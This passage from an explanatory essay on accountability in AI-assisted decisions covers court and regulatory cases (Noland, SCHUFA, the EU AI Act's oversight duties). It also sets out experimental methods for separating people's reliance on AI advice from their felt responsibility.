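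This reply shows how organisations can avoid a gap in responsibility, but it doesn't prove that somebody is responsible in every case. If nobody in the building understood the lift, the executive may have no individual to blame for that half-hour, though he could reasonably blame the company for installing it.

### Lawyers answer for what they file

Courts have generally held lawyers responsible for the documents they file, even when AI helped to write them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He had not read the final text before filing it, and said he hadn't known that such software produces fabricated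 material.

The court accepted none of this as an excuse. It held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a document he files, whatever its source. The lawyer seems to have thought ChatGPT would polish his sentences without changing the substance, much as a spell checker would. He was still responsible for the brief, and running it through more software did not count as verifying it. The court also declined to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the fabricated citations.

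The American Bar Association has applied lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI instead of writing a separate rule. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, covers the duties of competence, honesty towards courts and supervision of others' work. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and they have to check its output before relying on it in court. The opinion is advisory, but most US states base their binding rules on the association's model.

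How much the opinion needs checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate when compared with the documents. The office worker who samples invoices is similarly checking whether her software is still reliable. A good test can justify checking less, but the lawyer remains answerable for her advice to the client.

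Holding lawyers to their role is fairly easy to justify because they usually also have control. The lawyer in *Noland* could have looked up each case in a few minutes, so his conduct fits the description of weak automation bias. He also knew how he had produced the brief, while the judges saw only the finished text. If the court had excused him because he relied on AI, lawyers would have had less reason to read what they file.

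### When a score counts as the decision

Lawyers remain answerable however much they rely on AI. In European data protection law, by contrast, relying heavily on a score can change what kind of decision results and who counts as having made it. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating the score could itself be a decision "based solely on automated processing" under Article 22 of the GDPR.

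In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court reasoned in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR, so it can include the calculation of a probability about a person.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because according to the German court a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

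The court also wanted to prevent a gap in people's protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it had only done preparatory work, and the applicant would have no right to learn from SCHUFA how the automated decision worked. The lender would have to answer her questions but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A score that counts as an automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also have safeguards, such as the chance to contest the decision. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

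Under the judgment, accountability depends at least partly on who controls the decision. SCHUFA calculates a score the same way however much weight a lender gives it, but the legal status of that calculation depends on how heavily the lender relies on it. Having an employee formally approve each refusal doesn't protect SCHUFA if the employee always follows the score. The lender may still have to answer for the refusal, since the court was deciding whether SCHUFA had duties as well.

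The court didn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Refusal rates alone can't show how much a loan officer relied on it, because an officer who studies every file may refuse the same applicants as one who never opens them. European data protection authorities set out a better test in guidelines adopted in 2018. They require a human reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they warn companies against using token human involvement to escape Article 22.

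The Court of Justice's February 2025 decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* added to the duty to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the outcome might help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

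### Reviewers who take the blame without having control

A bank might respond to the SCHUFA judgment by hiring someone to review each score. If she has 400 files to review in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. She can't investigate an applicant's finances in that time, and her manager may ask questions if she overrules the score too often. Yet her name is on each refusal, so she is the obvious person to blame when one turns out to be wrong.

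The main objection to assigning accountability by role alone is that the reviewer becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" and draws blame away from the people higher up who chose the system.

The EU's AI Act responds by requiring that people who oversee an AI system are able to control it. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

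- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

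These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Article 14 addresses much of the objection, because a reviewer who lacks the authority to overrule a score doesn't provide the oversight the Act requires. But it sets no minimum time for each case, so the bank and its regulator could disagree about whether 72 seconds is enough. It also doesn't determine who must compensate an applicant when the reviewer misses an error. Making reviewers aware of automation bias won't be enough by itself, since explaining typical errors did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's simulation.

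Jovchevski and colleagues suggest designing the system to show evidence against its own recommendation. They call such evidence a "rebutting defeater". A diagnostic program could recommend one diagnosis and also display test results that point to another. The bank's program could show the reviewer that an applicant with a low score has paid rent on time for ten years. The reviewer would not have to search for this evidence, but she would still need time to weigh it. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many such prompts could overload people or become a formality, and a reviewer with 400 files might soon learn to click past them.

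## How an experiment can separate reliance from felt responsibility

A bank can count how often its reviewer overrules a credit score, but it can't tell from that count whether she opened the files or feels responsible for the refusals. A study therefore needs to measure reliance, checking and felt responsibility separately. It also has to change reliance and felt responsibility one at a time, because people who differ in one may differ in many other ways.

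### Measuring reliance by what people do

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their trust in an AI and their willingness to depend on it correlated at .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

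Counting how often people agree with an AI is a misleading measure of reliance, because someone who would have given the same answer without the AI still counts as having followed it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores agreement separately for right and wrong advice, which improves on a simple count but doesn't fix this problem.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by asking for an answer before showing the advice and for a final answer afterwards. They leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on herself. The remaining cases give two measures:

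- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after good advice.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of right first answers that she keeps after bad advice.

Suppose a recruiter's first answer is wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and she corrects 12 of them. Her RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6. In another 10 cases her first answer is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps 7 of her answers, so her RSR is 0.7. (Readers who look up the formulas in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) should know that it prints "RAIR" in front of both.)

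The two measures have to be read together. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never switches has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. A person who can tell good advice from bad will score high on both.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used these measures with online workers in Japan. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. Some participants had a single AI adviser, which was right 70% of the time.

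| Task, with one AI | Final answers that matched the AI's | Switched to the AI after disagreeing with it | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 86% | 54% | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Reoffending | 80% | 33% | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Dating | 82% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Participants agreed with the AI at least 80% of the time in every task, but much of that agreement came from people who had already reached the same answer. When participants disagreed with the AI about a defendant, they switched to its answer only a third of the time.

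The participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. In the income task, they gave up 51% of their right answers after bad advice (1 minus the RSR) and 59% of their wrong answers after good advice. In the dating task, they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong. This doesn't show that they were complacent, because a person's age, job and education aren't enough to determine what she earns, so participants often had no evidence that could have exposed the AI's error. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when an AI's errors have no detectable pattern, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. A study of complacency therefore needs conflict trials.

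Asking for a first answer may also reduce the overreliance it is meant to measure, because it makes people think about a case before they see the advice. A recruiter who opens a ranked list doesn't have to do that. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people engage with a problem instead of just accepting advice, among the methods that have improved reliance. Researchers could estimate this effect by showing some participants the advice straight away and comparing their final answers with the other participants' answers on the same conflict trials.

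RSR also excludes cases in which the person and the AI both start out wrong. A clerk may glance at an invoice, see nothing odd and get no alert from the software, although the attached receipt shows a different amount. Missing the difference would be an omission error, so researchers should also report how many of the AI's errors remain in people's final answers, whatever they answered first.

### Measuring checking and felt responsibility

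To measure checking, researchers can put the evidence behind links and log what each participant opens, when and for how long. They need the logs because someone who follows bad advice may still have checked it thoroughly. But a person can open a page without taking it in, as the students who searched circuit boards after a robot may have done, so researchers also need conflict trials to see whether the checking worked.

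Questions about felt responsibility should not mention the aid's work or checking. If a question asks about two things at once, they will appear linked in the answers even if they are unrelated. The NASA report's item about off-loading responsibility for gauges and Kupfer and colleagues' statement about checking because of the GDPR both break this rule.

Two studies from 2026 at least include separate questions about responsibility and reliance. Tsuchiya and Baba gave participants a questionnaire after the last case. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, gave theirs after an experiment in which 450 people reported illegal posts on an imitation social network, two-thirds of them with help from an AI.

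| Subject | Tsuchiya and Baba | Sekwenz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | "Do you think the responsibility for the decision's outcome lies with the AI?" | "I felt responsible for the outcomes of my reporting decisions when using AI assistance" |
| Reliance | "Did you feel that the AI guided your opinion?" | "I felt like I was just following the AI suggestions" instead of deciding for myself |
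| Control | "Did you feel that you made the decision on your own initiative?" | "I felt in control of my reporting decisions when using the AI assistance" |

Measuring initiative and responsibility separately can reveal differences that a combined score would hide. In the income task, people with three AI advisers rated their own initiative at 3.14 on a scale from 0 to 6, significantly lower than the 3.87 from people with one adviser. The two groups' ratings of the AI's responsibility, 1.72 and 1.57 respectively, did not differ significantly. With about 30 people per group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in responsibility.

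Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants about the AI's responsibility, so the answers measure felt responsibility only indirectly. A participant who thinks nobody is responsible for a guess about a stranger's income would give the same answer as one who takes full responsibility for it. On a scale that divides responsibility between a person and an adviser, like the one Leib and colleagues used, assigning more to the adviser necessarily leaves less for the person.

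Sekwenz and colleagues' question is better because it is about the participant's own responsibility for outcomes. If researchers removed its last four words, they could also put it to people who had no AI. Other suitable statements would be "These decisions are mine" and "If one of these decisions harms someone, I will be to blame". A felt duty to look for errors needs its own question and score.

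Researchers should measure felt responsibility after the last case but before revealing any results. Asking after every decision could remind people to check, and someone who has just learned that she approved a fraudulent claim may disown the decision to protect her pride.

### A design that changes two things

In an experiment, people could review expense claims. A participant reads a one-line summary and gives a first answer. She then sees whether an AI would approve the claim, opens the receipt and the company's rules if she wants to, and makes a final decision. Whenever the AI is wrong, the receipt shows it.

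The researchers randomly assign each person an AI that is right about either 70% or 95% of claims. They tell her the figure and show her the AI's record on some practice claims. They also randomly choose half of the people with each AI to sign their decisions alone, while the rest sign jointly with a colleague.

The colleague must not be able to see the receipts or change a decision. Otherwise, people who share the signature could reasonably check less because the colleague might catch their errors, and the researchers would mistake this sensible division of labour for a weaker sense of responsibility. Pay and the chance of an interview afterwards should also be the same for everyone.

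An accurate AI makes few errors, so the experiment needs many claims. With 50 claims, an AI that is right 95% of the time would make only two or three errors, and some participants' RSR would depend on a single answer. With 200 short claims, it would make 10 errors. The AI that is right 70% of the time should make the same 10 errors and 50 others, so researchers can compare the groups on identical conflict trials. If people's first answers are right 80% of the time, about eight of those 10 trials will count towards each person's RSR.

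The researchers can also decide in advance what counts as complacent. Suppose a missed error costs a participant 30 times as much as opening a receipt, and opening it always reveals the error. On average, checking a claim is worth 9 times its cost with the 70% AI and 1.5 times its cost with the 95% AI. Anyone who skips receipts is checking too little in either group, although the loss is much smaller with the better AI.

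The positions make different predictions about what will change:

| Position | What the researchers change | Reliance | Checking | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | AI is right 95% of the time, not 70% | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Independent | Person signs alone | No change | No change | Rises |
| Inverse | AI is right 95% of the time, not 70% | Rises | Falls | Falls |
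| Inverse | Person signs alone | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Linked by definition | AI is right 95% of the time, not 70% | Rises | No prediction | No prediction |
| Linked by definition | Person signs alone | No change if her priorities stay the same | No prediction | No prediction |

Both sides of the dispute expect people to check less when the AI is better, so a drop in checking can't settle it. The useful results are whether people feel less responsible with the better AI, and whether signing for the decision is enough by itself to make them rely on the AI less.

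Independence requires that neither reliance nor felt responsibility affect the other. Someone could instead hold that relying on an aid never weakens responsibility, but that feeling responsible makes a person take more care. They would expect sole signatories to check more and the better AI to leave felt responsibility unchanged. The design can detect this one-way relation, whereas a single correlation between reliance and responsibility would not show its direction.

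The definitional position is about causal share, which the researchers can calculate from the same answers. Suppose half of the claims are valid, and a participant is right about 80% of them and ignores the AI. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, her share is 0.96 with the 70% AI and 0.78 with the 95% AI. Changes in felt responsibility could not confirm or refute that calculation.

### A double dissociation

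The clearest evidence that reliance and felt responsibility are independent would be a double dissociation, in which each change affects only one of them. The better AI would raise reliance without changing how responsible people feel, and signing alone would make people feel more responsible without changing how much they rely on the AI.

The experiment needs to vary both the AI's accuracy and the signature. If the researchers varied only accuracy and found no change in felt responsibility, their questions might have been too crude to detect one. A clear effect of the signature on answers to the same questions would show that they can detect a change. Similarly, an effect of accuracy on reliance would show that the researchers could have detected an effect of the signature on reliance.

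Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found something close to half of this pattern in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, but they measured people's opinions of an AI instead of felt responsibility. They had 240 people rank three similarly attractive shares, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's own. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job or income. For an independently chosen half, it adapted its tone to their personality.

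Tailoring the arguments raised the share, from 35% to 59%, of people who changed their ranking, and moved rankings towards the AI's. The researchers detected no change in any of seven ratings of the AI, including its intelligence, trustworthiness and likeability. People did report that the AI had influenced them more, so they were at least partly aware of its influence.

The other half of a double dissociation would need a change to the AI that altered the ratings but not the decisions, and adapting the AI's tone did not detectably change the ratings either. Participants noticed the tone, and at least one of the ratings could vary, since people who started further from the AI's ranking judged its advice less correct. The shares also had no correct ranking, so the results show that people moved towards the AI's ranking but do not show whether they relied on it too much.

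Their method would still help with a weakness of the expense-claim design. If people felt less responsible with the 95% AI, they might be responding to its accuracy rather than to their reliance on it. Researchers could test this by keeping the AI's accuracy the same and changing only how persuasively it presents its advice. If reliance still rises and felt responsibility still falls, the AI's accuracy can't be the reason.

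Reliance and felt responsibility could still affect each other even if an experiment found a double dissociation. For example, people might feel equally responsible whether they follow an AI in 50% or 80% of disagreements, but much less responsible once they stop reading the claims at all.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

The independence view predicts that some things will not change, which is hard to show. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result means only that researchers lack evidence of a difference. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

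A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result if a difference of a given size exists. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power, researchers need about 98 people per group. With 21 per group, as in the circuit-board experiment, the power is about 25%, so about three out of four such studies would miss the difference.

The expense-claim design uses people efficiently because everyone counts in both comparisons. With 49 people in each of the four combinations, 98 have the better AI and 98 have the worse one, while 98 sign alone and 98 share the signature. Testing whether the AI's accuracy matters more to people who share the signature requires a larger sample. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the effect of accuracy between those who sign alone and those who share, the researchers would need about 196 people in each combination, or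 784 in all.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to support a claim of no meaningful difference, though no test can show that a difference is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter and then testing whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger in either direction.

Suppose the researchers decide that half a point on a seven-point scale of felt responsibility is the smallest difference that matters. Answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, so this is 0.4 standard deviations. Now suppose the groups differ by 0.1 points:

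| People per group | Difference | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.75 | Unclear, because a difference of half a point is still possible |
| 107 | 0.1 | −0.18 to 0.38 | Any difference is smaller than half a point |

Neither difference is significant, but only the larger study supports independence. With about 107 people per group, the equivalence test would have 80% power if the true difference were zero. If the smallest difference that mattered were half as large, the researchers would need about four times as many people.

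In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, one version of the AI recommended a legal category for each post, and another set out arguments for and against several categories. When the AI was right, 86.7% of people with the first version chose the correct category, compared with 82.0% of those with the second. The difference was not significant (*p* = .192). The researchers had decided to treat the versions as equivalent if they differed by less than five percentage points, but the data could not rule out a larger difference, so they called the result inconclusive.

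Researchers need a reason for their choice of margin that doesn't depend on the results. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where researchers treat 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale as the smallest difference that matters because patients start to say they feel slightly better at that point. Researchers could set a margin for felt responsibility similarly, by finding the smallest difference in ratings that goes with a difference in conduct, such as whether people report their own mistakes.

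### How poor measures hide a link

Unreliable measures make related things look less related. If a person would give noticeably different answers to the same question an hour later, part of her score is noise, and noise doesn't correlate with anything. Reliability runs from 0, when a score is all noise, to 1, when it contains none. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

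Suppose the true correlation between reliance and felt responsibility is −0.5, which would strongly support the inverse view. If a single question about responsibility has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of reliance has a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation will be about −0.3. The researchers would need about 87 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

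Asking four equally good questions instead of one would raise the reliability of the responsibility score from 0.5 to 0.8, and the observed correlation would be about −0.37. More conflict trials would improve the measure of reliance in the same way. Sekwenz and colleagues gave each person who used the AI only one planted error. That was enough to compare groups, and 74% of people who saw arguments chose correctly despite the error, compared with 46% of those who saw a recommendation. A single error would be a poor way to compare individuals, because each person can only pass or fail.

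The reliability of the reliance measure can also differ between groups. If the 95% AI made three errors and the 70% AI made 18, the measure would be much noisier for people with the better AI. Their reliance would then seem less closely related to their sense of responsibility, even if the true relation was the same in both groups. Comparing everyone on the same 10 errors avoids this.

### Finding out which came first

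On the inverse view, people check less because they feel less responsible. Researchers often test such claims with mediation analysis, which here would estimate how much of the AI's effect on checking passes through felt responsibility.

If the researchers only measured felt responsibility and checking, without manipulating either, the analysis can't establish which changed first. Suppose the AI's accuracy has a correlation of −0.3 with felt responsibility and −0.5 with checking, and the correlation between the two is 0.4. In an analysis with felt responsibility in the middle, about 16% of the effect of accuracy on checking would run through felt responsibility. But the analysis could also put checking in the middle, on the theory that people who notice they have stopped checking then feel less responsible. In that case, about 56% of the effect of accuracy on felt responsibility would run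 through checking.

Both analyses fit the same three correlations perfectly. The larger percentage doesn't make the second theory more likely, and a general trait such as conscientiousness could explain part of the link in either case. Randomly assigning the AI's accuracy doesn't help, because nobody has randomly assigned reliance or felt responsibility, which come after it.

The signature helps because it is a separate attempt to change felt responsibility. If people who sign alone feel more responsible and open more receipts, the signature must have caused both. But it may have made them check more for another reason, such as fear of an awkward conversation with a manager. In Wilkins's simulation, people who expected an interview behaved differently without saying that they felt more accountable. The researchers should therefore also ask participants how much they worry about being questioned,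 and try other ways of changing felt responsibility, such as letting people choose which claims to handle. If several different methods all increase both felt responsibility and checking, fear of a manager is a less likely explanation.

To test the opposite direction, the researchers could change checking directly, for instance by opening every receipt automatically for some participants and asking them afterwards how responsible they feel.

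### Adding real consequences

Most experiments on reliance use people who have little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or online workers, and that seven used a simulated AI. Tsuchiya and Baba reminded participants who judged defendants that such predictions matter in real life, and one wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility". But her answer didn't affect whether any defendant stayed in prison. In a real case, she might find that principle harder to keep when busy, or hold to it more firmly if she had to face the defendant.

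A field study could follow a company's expense teams for several months, long enough for people to get used to an AI that is nearly always right. An hour in a laboratory is too short for that. The company could introduce a more accurate version to teams at different times, in random order, and use a rota to decide who signs the claims. Its software would log which receipts people opened. The researchers would occasionally add an invented claim that the AI gets wrong, and remove it before anyone is paid.

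A hospital could not give doctors deliberately wrong advice about current patients, but it could mix in old scans whose diagnoses are already known, provided that the doctors' decisions about those scans affected no one's treatment. Doctors and clerks should know in general terms that test cases exist, although knowing this may make them check more than usual.

Field studies also need more people. Colleagues talk to each other and share a manager, so researchers usually have to assign whole teams to one condition or another, and ten people in one team provide less information than ten unconnected people. If teams have 10 members and a tenth of the variation in felt responsibility lies between teams, the number of people needed per group rises from 98 to about 186.

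Employees may also have good reasons not to admit that they feel little responsibility for their work, so an outside researcher should collect their answers and keep them from the employer. The researcher should do this before the company audits the claims, because an employee who knows she let a false claim through may be defending herself when she says whose decision it was.
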